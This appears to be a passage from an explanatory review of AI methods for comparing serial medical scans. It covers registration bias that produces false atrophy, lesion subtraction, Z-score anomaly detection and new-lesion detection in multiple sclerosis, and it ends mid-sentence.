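# AI comparison of serial medical scans: detecting change over time and avoiding false signs of progression

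## Why scans are compared over time and how a false sign of progression arises

Serial imaging means scanning the same patient at different times to follow a disease. A radiologist, the doctor who reads the images, compares the new scan with an earlier one, called a prior, and describes any difference in the findings, called interval change. The prior chosen as the starting point is the baseline. Software now does parts of this comparison, and a few research systems do all of it, from finding the lesions (areas of abnormal tissue) to writing the conclusion.

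Most of the work involves four kinds of image. An X-ray, or radiograph, is a flat shadow picture of the body. Computed tomography (CT) takes X-rays from many angles, and a computer builds cross-sections from them. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio waves. It shows the differences between soft tissues well, so neurologists rely on it. Positron emission tomography (PET) maps where an injected radioactive tracer collects, for instance in tumours that use a lot of sugar.

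### What hangs on the comparison

Cancer patients typically have a CT every few months, and the result decides whether treatment continues, according to *LesionAgent* (Rokuss, Valanarasu and colleagues, 2026). Clinical trials and many clinics use RECIST 1.1 (Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumours), a set of rules for turning lesion diameters into one of four categories: complete response, partial response, stable disease or progressive disease. The category also affects which treatment a patient can have next and whether a trial drug counts as effective, according to *Artificial Intelligence for RECIST-Based Radiologic Treatment Response Assessment in Solid Tumors* (Leszczyńska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2026).

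In lung cancer screening, the finding to assess is usually a nodule, a small spot that is usually harmless. Its growth rate is the best available clue to how aggressive it is. *Aggressiveness-guided nodule management for lung cancer screening in Europe* (Prokop, Schaefer-Prokop and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the European Society of Thoracic Imaging's recommendation, under which fast growth can lead to a diagnostic workup, while a nodule without substantial growth moves to a lower risk category. Part of the concern is overtreatment, meaning treatment of a cancer that would never have affected how long the person lived.

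Multiple sclerosis, an immune disease, leaves inflamed patches, or lesions, in the brain and spinal cord. These appear as bright spots on T2-weighted MRI, and new ones count as disease activity even when the patient feels well. *From MRI activity to treatment escalation in relapsing multiple sclerosis* (Buchka, Mansmann and Havla, 2026) cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of US neurologists regarded such activity without symptoms as the biological equivalent of a relapse, and 66% would consider changing treatment after two or more new lesions. The article is cautious about changing treatment on this basis, because new lesions are good evidence that inflammation has occurred but much weaker evidence about one person's future disability. Even establishing that inflammation has occurred requires comparable scans, and the *Expert Panel Consensus Guidelines of the German Society of Neuroradiology*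 recommend a technically comparable MRI no more than a year old.

In dementia, repeated MRI can track brain shrinkage, but the more urgent decisions concern drug safety. Lecanemab, an antibody that clears the protein amyloid from the brain in Alzheimer's disease, sometimes causes brain swelling. After reviewing six deaths, the US Food and Drug Administration added a scan before the third infusion to those already scheduled before the fifth, seventh and fourteenth. The FDA (2025) advises that patients also need a baseline MRI from the year before treatment. According to *Amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA) in Alzheimer's disease*, treatment may continue with monthly scans if the swelling is mild and causes no symptoms, but should be suspended if it is moderate or causes symptoms.

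Intensive care patients are scanned at much shorter intervals. Staff bring a mobile X-ray machine to the bed, sometimes daily, to see whether fluid in or around the lungs is clearing. *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* holds 215,381 such images from 47,724 patients at one German university hospital, about four and a half per patient. The patients' position and their distance from the X-ray source varied between exposures, and either can make a heart look bigger when it has not changed.

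### One patient, step by step

In an invented example, a woman whose bowel cancer has spread to her liver and lungs had a CT before chemotherapy and another two months into it. A third has now arrived.

A person or program has to choose the prior, the earlier scan used for comparison. RECIST needs two priors, because it judges response against the baseline and progression against the smallest tumour measurement so far. Hospital archives usually offer a prior automatically by body region, which can miss useful scans. *Natural Language Processing and Graph Theory* gives the example of a neck CT that includes the top of the lungs. It also cites Kim and Mansfield's analysis of radiology errors, which attributed 5% to failing to consult earlier scans and 6% to trusting the earlier report too much.

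The next step is to align the two scans. The patient lay in a slightly different position for the second scan and held her breath at a different depth, so her liver is higher or lower than before. Registration computes the transformation that aligns the scans, and any mismatch that remains is called misregistration.

The software then finds the lesions and segments them, marking which voxels (3D pixels) belong to each. This is difficult even for radiologists, whose sensitivity for lung nodules ranges from 51 to 83% in the work that Rokuss and colleagues cite. A nodule that everyone missed on the earlier scan can look new on the later one. Next, the software matches each lesion to its counterpart on the earlier scan, a step known as lesion correspondence. If two neighbouring liver lesions have merged, or one has vanished, the program may match the wrong lesions.

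Under RECIST, the reader then chooses up to five target lesions, at most two per organ, measures their diameters and adds them up. Suppose the sum was 80 mm at baseline and 60 mm at two months. This 25% fall is short of the 30% needed for a partial response, so the patient had stable disease. Progression now requires a sum at least 20% and at least 5 mm above the smallest so far, which here means 72 mm or more. If the new sum is 71 mm, she still has stable disease and will probably stay on her drug, but at 72 mm she is classed as having progressive disease and may be taken off it. A definite new lesion would also count as progression, whatever the sum.

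Two careful readers can easily differ by a total of one millimetre across several lesions. In *Reliability of Automated RECIST 1.1 and Volumetric RECIST Target Lesion Response Evaluation*, three radiologists measured tumours in 58 patients with melanoma and agreed very closely on the diameters. They still disagreed about "progressive disease" in six patients, probably because the categories have fixed cutoffs, so a small difference in measurement can change the category. Agreement on measurements also depends on radiologists measuring the same lesions, which they often do not do in everyday reading. Rokuss and colleagues cite a finding that two radiologists choose the same target lesions in only 41% of patients.

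Because each step works on the output of the one before, an early error carries through to the report. Rokuss and colleagues used fixed rules to join existing models for detection, registration and tracking, and the resulting chain falsely reported progression at 33 of 56 follow-ups. When a language model operated the same tools and rejected doubtful outputs before a rule engine applied RECIST, the number fell to two. The comparison is harsh on the fixed chain, which accepted every candidate lesion, since a single spurious "new" lesion is enough for a verdict of progression. But both setups used the same component models, so the comparison isolates the effect of checking their outputs along the way.

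Other models skip the chain and take both images at once, learning directly from pairs labelled as better, worse or unchanged. *Symmetric Siamese Networks for Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Change Detection* (Işık and Eren, 2026) describes training on 14,043 pairs of chest X-rays and shows the advantage over a model that sees only the latest image. The one-image version did little or no better than guessing at separating findings that had cleared from findings that were never there, because a clear lung looks the same in both cases. A drawback of the paired design is that a radiologist may have no outline, match or diameter to check when the answer looks odd.

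### Where a measured change comes from

Subedi, Rajakaruna and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven techniques for translational neuroscience and personalized neuro-health*, describe the central difficulty of the field as separating real pathology from the effects of patient positioning, imaging protocol and the natural deformation of organs. It helps to write this down as a sum:

**measured change = true disease change + other biological change + acquisition effect + alignment error + algorithm error**

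True disease change is what the doctor wants to measure. Other biological change is a real change in the body without disease progression, such as a deeper breath, a fuller bladder, a brain holding less water, or swelling caused by the treatment. The acquisition effect comes from how the image was made, which includes the scanner and the acquisition protocol (its settings, the contrast agent, the timing, and the reconstruction that turns raw data into a picture). Alignment error is the misregistration that remains after the two scans have been lined up. Algorithm error covers the software's mistakes, such as drawing a boundary too wide or missing a lesion on one date and finding it on the other. If a person does the measuring, their mistakes also belong in this category.

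The sum is a way to account for the measured change, and it has limits. A single pair of scans gives only the total, not the separate terms on the right. The terms also aren't independent. For example, thick CT slices blur the edge of a small nodule, the segmentation then draws the edge in the wrong place, and whether to count the resulting error under acquisition or algorithm is a matter of convention. A yes-or-no finding such as a new lesion has no quantity to add up, but the possible causes are the same.

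One way to estimate the error terms is to scan a patient twice on the same day. The disease has had no time to change, so nearly all of the measured difference is error. Prokop and colleagues recommend such pairs as the ideal basis for judging how repeatable a measurement is. But a same-day pair usually shares a scanner and software, so it is little help in estimating the error that arises when those change. The *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* of Australia's lung screening programme cites a similar limitation in a study which suggested that a 15% rise in nodule volume might already be real growth. All the study's participants were scanned on one CT machine and assessed by one set of readers using the same software. Because the national programme uses many scanners, it kept its threshold at 25%.

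False progression occurs when a report or measurement indicates that disease has worsened although it has not. The true disease change in the sum is zero or negative, but the other terms push the total over the threshold. As a result, someone in a screening programme may undergo a workup for a harmless nodule, and the woman with bowel cancer may be taken off a drug that was working.

The opposite mistake is false stability, in which the disease has advanced but the comparison fails to show it. Errors can cause this by cancelling out real growth, and so can a poor choice of prior scan. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology*, a collection of teaching cases, describes a 71-year-old man with a small nodule in the left lung who was being followed after surgery for colon cancer. The radiologist compared each CT only with the one just before it and reported no change, but the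 whole series showed steady growth of the nodule, which was a metastasis. The radiologist could have missed the growth even if every measurement was accurate, because the change between consecutive scans was too small to notice.

A higher threshold for calling progression reduces false alarms but misses more real growth, at least until the next scan. A claim that a tool has reduced false progression therefore means little without the number of true progressions it missed.

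### The research so far

In *Deep Learning for Longitudinal Medical Imaging*, a scoping review from October 2026, Mussa, Tak and colleagues tried to map how much of the research has been built around comparing scans. (Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks; a scoping review charts what exists without pooling the results.) They screened 1,744 records, read 228 papers in full and kept 102, published between 2018 and 2025.

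Of the 102 studies, 48% covered neurological disorders, mostly Alzheimer's disease, and 67% used MRI. Lung conditions made up 11%, and 10% used CT, the main scan type for cancer follow-up. This imbalance exists because Alzheimer's researchers have large public collections of repeated brain scans, and most other specialties have nothing similar. In 56% of the studies the task was classification, often sorting patients by diagnosis, which is different from deciding whether one patient's disease has grown since the last scan. About half the studies compared a model given several scans with a model given one. The model given several scans performed better every time, but the papers were inconsistent in reporting by how much and whether the difference was significant.

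Only 24% had external validation, meaning a test on patients from outside the data used to build the model. This is the most worrying figure in the review for false progression, because the acquisition effect differs between hospitals and a model without such a test may work reliably only on one hospital's scanners.

Mussa and colleagues most often rejected papers at the full-text stage because the model had been trained on single time points and its outputs compared afterwards. That may be a fair rule for a review of models that learn from sequences, but it excludes much of the step-by-step software described above. They also excluded models based on registration, large language models and all preprints, so the 102 studies in their review are a poor guide to how much comparison software exists or how well the newest of it works.

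Other reviews fill some of the gap. Im, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on the Use of Registration-Based Change Tracking Methods*, covered 69 articles on aligning scans and then measuring the difference, 30 of them on multiple sclerosis. Very little has been published on the full task of assigning a RECIST category. Leszczyńska and colleagues searched five databases in December 2025 and found 1,947 records, but only four studies met their criteria. Two used radiologists' written reports, and the other two used images from 116 and 58 patients. The smaller of these was the melanoma study in which the readers disagreed about six patients.

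## Aligning two scans of the same patient

If a program subtracted one of the bowel cancer patient's CTs from the next, the upper edge of her liver would show up as a band of change, because she held her breath at a different depth each time. Registration removes such differences before anyone looks for disease. The program leaves one scan unchanged (the fixed image) and transforms the other (the moving image) until the same anatomy lines up. Researchers have usually fixed the baseline and moved the follow-up, which in Alzheimer's research made brains appear to shrink faster than they did.

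### How the program finds a match

Registration is a search in which the program tries a transformation, scores how well the two images agree, adjusts the transformation and repeats until the score stops improving.

The score comes from a similarity measure. CT has a standard brightness scale, so for two CTs a program can add up the squared differences in brightness between matching voxels. MRI has no such scale, so programs that align MRI scans often use cross-correlation, which compares the pattern of light and dark around each point and ignores an overall change in brightness. Mutual information, another option, measures how well the brightness at a point in one image predicts the brightness at the same point in the other. It can even align an MRI with a CT, although bone is dark on MRI and white on CT.

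Transformations differ in how much they can change an image. A rigid transformation only shifts and rotates it, using three numbers for each, which is nearly enough for an adult head because the skull keeps its shape. An affine transformation can also stretch and skew the image, and takes twelve numbers. Lungs and livers need a deformable transformation, which can move each small region separately. Some deformable transformations are fairly coarse. *Longitudinal Assessment of Global and Regional Rate of Grey Matter Atrophy* (Crivello, Tzourio-Mazoyer and colleagues, 2014) used 1,536 numbers to fit each older person's brain to a common template. Giving every voxel its own displacement takes about 12 million numbers for a cube 160 voxels on a side.

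The images alone can't settle 12 million numbers. Inside an evenly grey stretch of liver, countless arrangements of arrows give the same picture, and most of them are physically absurd. The program therefore looks for the transformation φ that makes this sum as small as possible:

**E(φ) = mismatch(F, M∘φ) + λ × roughness(φ)**

F is the fixed image and M∘φ is the moving image after the transformation. Mismatch is low when similarity is high, and roughness is high where neighbouring points move in very different directions. The weight λ sets how much smoothness matters relative to a close match. *Symmetric Diffeomorphic Modeling of Longitudinal Structural MRI* (Ashburner and Ridgway, 2013) uses a sum of this form, with squared brightness differences for the mismatch. The roughness penalty applies to a velocity field, which gives each point a direction and speed, so the image deforms like a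 flowing liquid. A smooth flow can be reversed, so tissue never tears or folds over itself. Such transformations are called diffeomorphic.

The program then redraws the moving image on the grid of the fixed one. The new grid points fall between the old voxels, so the program estimates their brightness from neighbouring voxels, which is called interpolation. Halfway between a voxel of brightness 100 and one of 40, linear interpolation gives 70. The redrawn scan has slightly softer edges and slightly less noise than a scan left on its own grid.

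### One millimetre and a small lesion

Registration always leaves some error, and it matters most for small lesions. Take a spherical lesion 6 mm across, with a volume of 113 mm³, that has not changed at all between two scans. Suppose misregistration puts the two copies 1 mm apart. When two spheres of radius r have their centres a distance d apart, they share this fraction of their volume:

**overlap = 1 − 3d/(4r) + d³/(16r³)**

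With a lesion radius of r = 3 mm and an alignment error of d = 1 mm, the overlap is about 75% (a Dice score of 0.75). A voxel-by-voxel comparison would show 28 mm³ of apparently new lesion on one side and the same volume apparently gone from the other. If the error were 2 mm, the overlap would fall to 52%. For a lesion 20 mm across, a 1 mm error would reduce the overlap by less than 8%.

The lesion's volume is still 113 mm³ when measured separately on each scan. Misregistration therefore has little effect on a growth measurement based on two separate outlines, but it can cause errors in software that subtracts one scan from the other or matches lesions by their overlap.

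### Too stiff or too flexible

A deformable transformation could remove the 1 mm error, but it could also remove a real change. Suppose the lesion has grown from 6 mm to 8 mm across, which moves its edge outwards by 1 mm and more than doubles its volume. If λ is low, the program may squeeze the larger lesion to fit the old outline, and subtracting the scans will then show no change. A high λ preserves the lesion's new size but leaves nearby distortions from breathing uncorrected, so unchanged lesions will look partly new. This trade-off is called the regularisation dilemma, after the technical name for the smoothness penalty. No single λ solves it, because a growing tumour and a moving liver can displace tissue by the same distance.

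Growth that disappears from the aligned image can still be measured from the transformation φ, using the Jacobian determinant, J = det(∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ). This is the factor by which φ changes the volume of a tiny cube of tissue at a given point. If φ takes baseline positions to follow-up positions, a value of 0.98 means the tissue there has shrunk by 2%, and 1.02 means it has grown by 2%. The average over the whole enlarged lesion would be about 2.37.

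The penalty also affects this number, since a stiff transformation spreads a local change over the surrounding tissue. *Simulating Longitudinal Brain MRIs with Known Volume Changes and Realistic Variations* notes that estimates of atrophy, or tissue loss, depend on a model's assumptions and settings, which often have no direct link to the way a disease destroys tissue. In *Bias in estimation of hippocampal atrophy using deformation-based morphometry*, Yushkevich, Avants and colleagues (2010) used two deformable registration programs on scans of the same people to measure a year's shrinkage of the hippocampus, a small structure important for memory. The two sets of results shared only 38% of their variance. There was no independent record of the true shrinkage to show which program was closer.

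Neural networks have made registration faster but have not resolved the dilemma. A conventional program starts a new search for each pair of scans. A registration network is trained beforehand on many pairs, as an optimiser adjusts its weights so that its transformations keep a sum like E low on average. It can then align a new pair in a single pass. The developers still have to choose λ, usually before training begins.

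In *Pathology Randomization for Synthetic Priors and Zero-Shot Detection*, Roberts, Hossain and colleagues (2026) trained a network entirely on artificial scans generated from 1,033 maps of healthy brains. The network takes in both images and outputs a velocity field. Because the researchers knew the anatomy behind every artificial scan, they could define mismatch as one minus the Dice score of the brain structures, without comparing brightness. They also drew lesions into about half of the moving images and left the fixed images healthy. The loss covers only the healthy structures, so the network isn't directly rewarded for squeezing a lesion away. However, the network's task was to align patients with a standard brain atlas. Aligning a follow-up with a baseline is a different test because the alignment must preserve the lesion's growth.

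### From alignment to brain volume change

In brain imaging, registration can both prepare the scans for measurement and provide the measurement itself. This measurement is often the percentage change in brain volume, which researchers commonly calculate by tracking the brain's edge or by adding up Jacobian determinants. *Measuring brain atrophy with a generalized formulation of the boundary shift integral* (Prados, Cardoso and colleagues, 2015) describes two edge-based methods, SIENA and the boundary shift integral. Both align the scans with a linear transformation, which involves no local deformation, so any shrinkage remains visible as a gap at the edge.

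SIENA stands for Structural Image Evaluation, using Normalization, of Atrophy. It uses the skull to keep the two scans at the same scale, then measures how far the brain's edge has moved at points all over its surface, at right angles to that surface. It converts the average movement into a percentage of brain volume. The movements are tiny. In a brain of 1,200 ml with a traced surface of 1,800 cm², an average inward shift of 0.05 mm would mean a loss of 9 ml, or 0.75%.

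The boundary shift integral works with brightness. On the usual type of MRI for this purpose, brain tissue is bright and the fluid around it is dark. The program matches the brightness of the two scans and picks out the band of voxels around the brain's edge where the outlines might differ. It rescales brightness in this band so that fluid counts as 0 and brain as 1, and cuts off anything beyond those limits. Then it subtracts:

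**volume lost = voxel volume × sum of (baseline brightness − follow-up brightness)**

A voxel that changed from all brain to all fluid adds one voxel to the loss, and a voxel that faded from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 0.3. The method can therefore measure edge movements much smaller than a voxel. Prados and colleagues refined it by weighting each voxel by how likely the two outlines were to disagree there. They calculated that this would modestly reduce the number of patients needed in each arm of an Alzheimer's trial, from 211 to 183.

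An error in overall scale distorts the results of edge-based methods more than a small sideways shift does. A shift adds apparent tissue on one side of the brain and removes it on the other, so the errors largely cancel over the whole brain. A scale error of 0.1% in every direction changes the apparent volume by 0.3%. For comparison, Crivello and colleagues followed 1,172 healthy older people, who lost 0.83% of their grey matter a year.

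Jacobian integration uses a deformable transformation. Someone outlines the region of interest once, and the program adds up the local volume changes inside it. *Multivariate dynamical modelling of structural change during development*, for instance, classified the tissue on one average image per person and multiplied the result by the Jacobian determinants to get volumes at each visit. Yushkevich and colleagues filled the hippocampus with a mesh of small tetrahedra, applied the deformation to the corners and compared the total volume before and after. This avoids mixing in values from the neighbouring fluid, which expands as the hippocampus shrinks.

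Outlining a region only once avoids the errors that a second outline could introduce. Using this approach, Yushkevich and colleagues found that healthy people lost an average of 0.7% of hippocampal volume a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. An earlier study that they cite outlined the hippocampus separately on each scan and found a similar average loss, 0.8%, but with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. The studies used different groups of people and scanner strengths, but the difference in spread is too large to dismiss. An error of several points a year would make a method almost useless for a single patient.

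### Exaggerated shrinkage in Alzheimer's research

This precision made registration attractive to drug developers, who hoped to test Alzheimer's treatments in smaller and shorter trials. Much of the work used scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a US and Canadian project launched in 2003 that set out to follow about 800 older people. But if a registration program handles the baseline and follow-up scans differently, the difference in processing can look like atrophy. Measuring each scan separately avoids this risk, because a person outlining a hippocampus need not know which scan came first.

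Yushkevich and colleagues tested for this with 80 people who had mild cognitive impairment, meaning memory or thinking problems short of dementia, and 57 healthy people. Each visit included two scans of the same kind, one shortly after the other. The researchers randomly called one scan the baseline and the other the follow-up, then measured the "atrophy" between them. The right answer was zero. They also measured real one-year changes with the same settings, and found these average losses of hippocampal volume:

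| How the program treated the scans | Same-day pair | One year, healthy | One year, mild cognitive impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed only the follow-up, interpolating it twice | 5.15% | 6.78% | 8.25% |
| Transformed only the follow-up, interpolating it once | 3.12% | 4.42% | 5.80% |
| Split the transformation equally between both scans | 0.08% | 0.69% | 2.04% |

When the program transformed only the baseline, the error changed sign and the hippocampus appeared to grow by 3.30% within a single visit.

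The most likely cause is blur from interpolation. If the program rotates only the follow-up into place, that scan enters the deformable stage slightly blurred, while the baseline is still sharp. The deformable stage makes the two images more alike, partly by moving tissue edges to compensate for the difference in sharpness. Real change over a few months is so small that this false movement can exceed it.

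The bias barely affected comparisons between groups. Patients lost about 1.4 percentage points more than healthy people whether the program transformed one scan or both, because the false loss was much the same in everyone. In an individual patient's result, the false loss remains because there is no comparison group to subtract. When the program transformed only one scan, a typical healthy person seemed to lose 4.42% of the hippocampus in a year, more than twice the loss found in people with impairment when it transformed both. A doctor who compared that biased result with published norms from an unbiased method could easily have mistaken normal ageing for disease progression.

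This bias could also have ruined a drug trial. Suppose a trial is designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% slowing of the total measured loss. It would need about 220 patients in each arm based on the even-handed figures, but about 24 based on the one-sided figures. A trial with 24 in each arm would very probably miss a drug that worked, because no drug can slow the false shrinkage that the software adds. Researchers often compare measurement techniques by the trial size they would require, according to *Assessing atrophy measurement techniques in dementia* (2015). A bias of this kind could therefore make a poor method look like the best one. Yushkevich and colleagues recommend first subtracting the loss in healthy people, which largely removes the distortion.

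The public dispute was about a different study, *Mapping Alzheimer's disease progression in 1309 MRI scans* (2010), the largest of its kind at the time. Kim, Avants and colleagues (2013) recount the dispute in *Methodological considerations in longitudinal morphometry of traumatic brain injury*. Hua and colleagues had aligned every follow-up scan to the same baseline and added up the Jacobian changes. Measured atrophy jumped between the baseline and the first follow-up, then increased steadily. In a 2011 critique, Thompson and Holland objected that nothing in the biology of the disease would slow shrinkage so suddenly. If atrophy is steady, a straight line through the measurements should reach zero at the time of the baseline scan. Here the line missed zero by 1.4% of brain tissue, about as much as the true change the researchers were looking for. Later analyses found the same jump in healthy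 people, which made a disease explanation even less plausible.

The original team accepted that the method was biased and revised it to treat the two scans alike. This reduced the offset from 1.4% to 0.28%. It also raised the team's estimates of how many patients a trial would need by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4, although these were still far below the critics' figures. A later paper, *Unbiased tensor-based morphometry*, reported essentially steady atrophy in healthy people over two years, with no detectable bias.

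Yushkevich and colleagues traced the error mainly to the rigid stage and found that one-sidedness in the deformable stage made little difference, whereas the larger study traced it mostly to the deformable stage. Both findings may be right, because the studies used different software. *Influence of APOE Genotype on Hippocampal Atrophy over Time* reports that some deformable algorithms penalise expansion more than shrinkage. Such an algorithm would be biased towards finding atrophy even if the blur in the two scans matched perfectly. Fixing one stage may therefore not be enough, so developers have to test the whole program.

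The problem was probably widespread, since Ashburner and Ridgway estimated in 2013 that most studies of repeated scans in the previous decade had used some form of one-sided registration. The practice continued after the dispute, for example in a 2014 study in which Crivello and colleagues aligned each follow-up scan to its baseline.

### Remedies and their limits

For two scans, the simplest remedy is to align both to a point halfway between them. If the follow-up needs a 4° turn to match the baseline, the program turns each scan 2° in opposite directions, and both receive similar blur. To find the halfway transformation, it takes the matrix square root of the full transformation, which produces the full transformation when applied twice. The deformable stage should also be inverse-consistent, meaning that swapping the two scans produces the exact inverse of the original transformation.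 Kim and colleagues note that when an algorithm can't guarantee this, a researcher can run it in both directions and average the measured changes. The same precaution makes sense for a learned network, since an ordinary network with two inputs may give a different answer when their order is reversed.

When a patient has three or more scans, the change from the first to the second plus the change from the second to the third may not equal the change measured directly from the first to the third. Ashburner and Ridgway solve this with a within-subject template, an average image of one person's brain to which the program aligns every scan, so no visit has a special role. The template's position is a compromise, because the average of several rotations and shifts has no perfect mathematical definition. *Spatio-Temporal Regularization for Longitudinal Registration to Subject-Specific 3d Template*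 (Guizard, Fonov and colleagues, 2015) describes similar templates in the widely used programs FreeSurfer and SPM12. In a clinic, each new scan changes the average, so the software has to recalculate the earlier results or leave the new scan out of the template.

Treating the scans even-handedly removes most of the error that comes from their order, but not differences already in the images. MRI brightness varies smoothly across the picture, in a pattern that depends partly on how the patient lies in the coil that receives the signal. Guizard and colleagues warn that if this pattern changes between visits, registration may show false atrophy or growth. Their program estimates and corrects the difference while it builds the template. It also fits a straight line to each point's movement over time, which suppresses noise from single visits but may partly smooth away a real change of pace, such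 as a sudden acceleration.

The same-day test also can't detect every bias. It reveals one that adds a fixed amount to every result, but a method that measured only 80% of any real change would pass, since 80% of zero is still zero. Yushkevich and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest such an error as one possible reason why their even-handed method found less shrinkage than the study with separate outlines. To detect the error, researchers need scans with a known change that isn't zero, so they have used simulated ones. In one such experiment that Yushkevich and colleagues discuss, deformable registration underestimated the shrinkage typical of Alzheimer's disease, the opposite of the error that had caused the dispute.

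## Finding new lesions and following old ones

Once two scans are aligned, the software has to find anything that has appeared since the last one and keep track of what was already there. The oldest way of finding new lesions is subtraction, which works voxel by voxel:

**difference = current scan − registered prior**

When an earlier scan is subtracted from a later one, unchanged tissue cancels out to nearly zero and a new lesion stands out as a bright or dark spot. Researchers have used this method to look for new multiple sclerosis lesions on MRI, and for bone metastases and lung nodules on CT. Subtraction needs no training data and can show any kind of abnormality, including one nobody was looking for.

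It also shows every harmless change, such as a band along the liver when the patient took a deeper breath for one of the scans. Bowel loops move and change shape as their contents pass through, so even deformable registration can't match them fully. In PET, some harmless changes come from the tracer, and better alignment can't remove them. The most common tracer, FDG, is a radioactive form of sugar that drains into the urine, so the bladder looks bright, and how bright varies from scan to scan. Heart muscle also takes up more sugar on some days than on others.

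*Unsupervised anomaly detection for longitudinal comparison in whole-body PET/CT images* (Nakao and colleagues, 2026) compared subtraction with using the current PET scan alone. The scans came from a health-screening programme in Tokyo and included 261 people with newly abnormal uptake and 422 without. At a setting that produced five false marks per person, subtraction found 37.5% of the new lesions, only slightly more than the 35.9% found with the current scan alone.

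### Learning how much normal scans vary

The alternative that Nakao and colleagues tested still compares the scans, but it judges each difference by how much that part of the body normally varies. They trained a neural network on repeated scans of 3,000 people with no abnormal findings, taken about a year apart. From the prior PET and both CTs, the network predicts the current PET. For every voxel it gives an expected brightness μ and a standard deviation σ, which is large where healthy people's scans vary a lot. The program then compares the prediction with P, the actual brightness:

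**Z = (P − μ) / σ**

Suppose the network predicts a brightness of 8 in the bladder, with a standard deviation of 5. An actual value of 14 gives a Z-score of 1.2. If the network predicts 0.5 in the lung, with a standard deviation of 0.2, an actual value of 2 gives a Z-score of 7.5, although the difference from the prediction is only a quarter as large. A voxel needed a score above 2 to count as part of a possible lesion.

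The network could make the error term small by predicting a huge σ everywhere. To prevent this, training minimises the sum of (P − μ)²/(2σ²) + log σ over all voxels. A larger σ shrinks the first term but increases the second, so it lowers the sum only where predictions are often wrong. Areas that are hard to align vary more in the training scans, so the network predicts a larger σ there, which also makes the method tolerant of misregistration.

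With five false marks per person, the method found 72.8% of new lesions, nearly twice as many as subtraction. The researchers also used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each method separated image slices containing a new lesion from slices of normal scans. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal slice scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

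| Region | Current PET alone | Subtraction | Z-score method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 0.700 | 0.881 | 0.925 |
| Chest | 0.784 | 0.853 | 0.918 |
| Abdomen | 0.766 | 0.814 | 0.824 |
| All regions together | 0.700 | 0.757 | 0.881 |

Subtraction did worse on all regions together than on any single region, probably because no single cutoff suits them all. A harmless change in the bladder can be larger than the change caused by a tumour in the neck. The Z-score puts the regions on a common scale, which probably explains much of its overall advantage. In the abdomen, where bowel and bladder cause the most trouble, the Z-score was barely better than subtraction.

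The prior scans also improved accuracy less than the method's design would suggest. A version that predicted the current PET from the current CT alone reached an AUC of 0.868, against 0.881 for the full method. This may be because everyone in the test with a lesion had a normal previous scan, so any abnormal spot was new. For the same reason, the test can't measure how often the method would mistake an old lesion for a new one in a cancer patient who already has several. All the scans came from one scanner, and no radiologist has yet tried reading with the Z-score maps.

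### Weighting the difference by image quality

*TopoGate* (Cho, 2026) addressed the harder question of whether a nodule is new or was already there. It used 152 pairs of low-dose lung CTs from 122 people in a US screening trial. Annotators had marked each nodule as truly new or as "pseudo-new", meaning already present on the earlier scan. Low-dose scans are noisy, and the reconstruction kernel, the filter that sets how sharp a CT looks, may differ between visits. Noise or a change of kernel can create a false difference around an old nodule.

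The model has one small network that looks at the nodule on the new scan and another that looks at the difference image. A learned weight α, between 0 and 1, combines their scores:

**combined score = α × appearance score + (1 − α) × difference score**

The weight α depends on how sharp the new scan is, how similar the two aligned images are, and how little the tissue's topology (its pattern of connected parts and holes) has changed. Greater similarity lowers α, so the difference image counts more when alignment looks good. A sharper new scan or a more stable topology raises α, so the new scan's appearance counts more.

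TopoGate's AUC was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for a version that used only the topological measurements, 0.57 for the difference image alone, and 0.55 for appearance alone. In a separate analysis, removing poor-quality pairs raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.68 and reduced the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.14 to 0.12. These results are modest. An AUC of 0.65 means the model ranked a pseudo-new nodule above a truly new one about a third of the time. Cho presents the model as a way to reduce false new-lesion alarms but does not report how many alarms it prevented or how many real lesions it missed.

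The quality measures have weaknesses too. When Cho added artificial noise to the new scans, α rose, which the paper treats as evidence that the model relies less on subtraction when subtraction is unreliable. But the sharpness measure responds to all fine detail, including noise, so a noisier scan can count as sharper. The similarity measure covers the small cube around the nodule, where a real new lesion also makes the two images less alike. The model may therefore give the difference image less weight when it shows a real change.

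### New lesions in multiple sclerosis

New lesions are easier to look for in the brain because the scans need little more than rigid alignment. Most recent methods give both scans to a U-Net, a neural network that condenses an image to capture its context and then restores the detail so that it can label every voxel. For training, experts outline only the new lesions, so the network has to learn to label a bright patch only if the earlier scan shows normal tissue in the same place.

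The main public test of such networks was MSSEG-2, a competition held in 2021. *Automatic methods for multiple sclerosis new lesions detection and segmentation* (Commowick, Combès and colleagues, 2023) describes its data, which came from 100 patients in the French national registry. Each patient had two FLAIR scans (a type of MRI that darkens fluid so that lesions stand out) taken one to three years apart. Four neuroradiologists outlined the new lesions, a senior colleague settled their disagreements, and a program merged the outlines into a reference. The organisers gave competitors scans from 40 patients for training and withheld the other 60 for testing. According to *Longitudinal detection of new MS lesions using deep learning*, they kept all scans from GE machines for the test set, to check whether the programs worked on scanners from an unfamiliar manufacturer.

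The task is hard even for experts. In the 32 test patients with new lesions, each expert found between 41% and 65% of the lesions in the reference. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of real lesions found with the share of marked lesions that were real, ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. These figures may overstate their accuracy, since the reference came partly from their own outlines. But in the 28 patients with no new lesions, the four experts together marked only about five false ones.

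The best F1 score among the competing programs was 0.541. D'Albis, Lemke and Grilo, with colleagues at the Berlin company Mediaire, built the winning program, which examined slices in three directions and combined the results by vote. It worked best when it counted only lesions found in all three directions. It performed about as well as the experts when measured against a reference that its developers describe as unbiased. Commowick and colleagues concluded that the competing programs could be more sensitive than experts but produced more false positives, which here are false signs of disease activity.

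Routine clinical scans are more varied. Hindsholm, Langkilde and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal deep learning-based segmentation of multiple sclerosis lesions in a local clinical cohort*, trained a two-scan network called LongiSeg on patients from a Copenhagen hospital. The version they used for new lesions performs a kind of subtraction inside the network, on its internal maps of features such as edges and bright patches:

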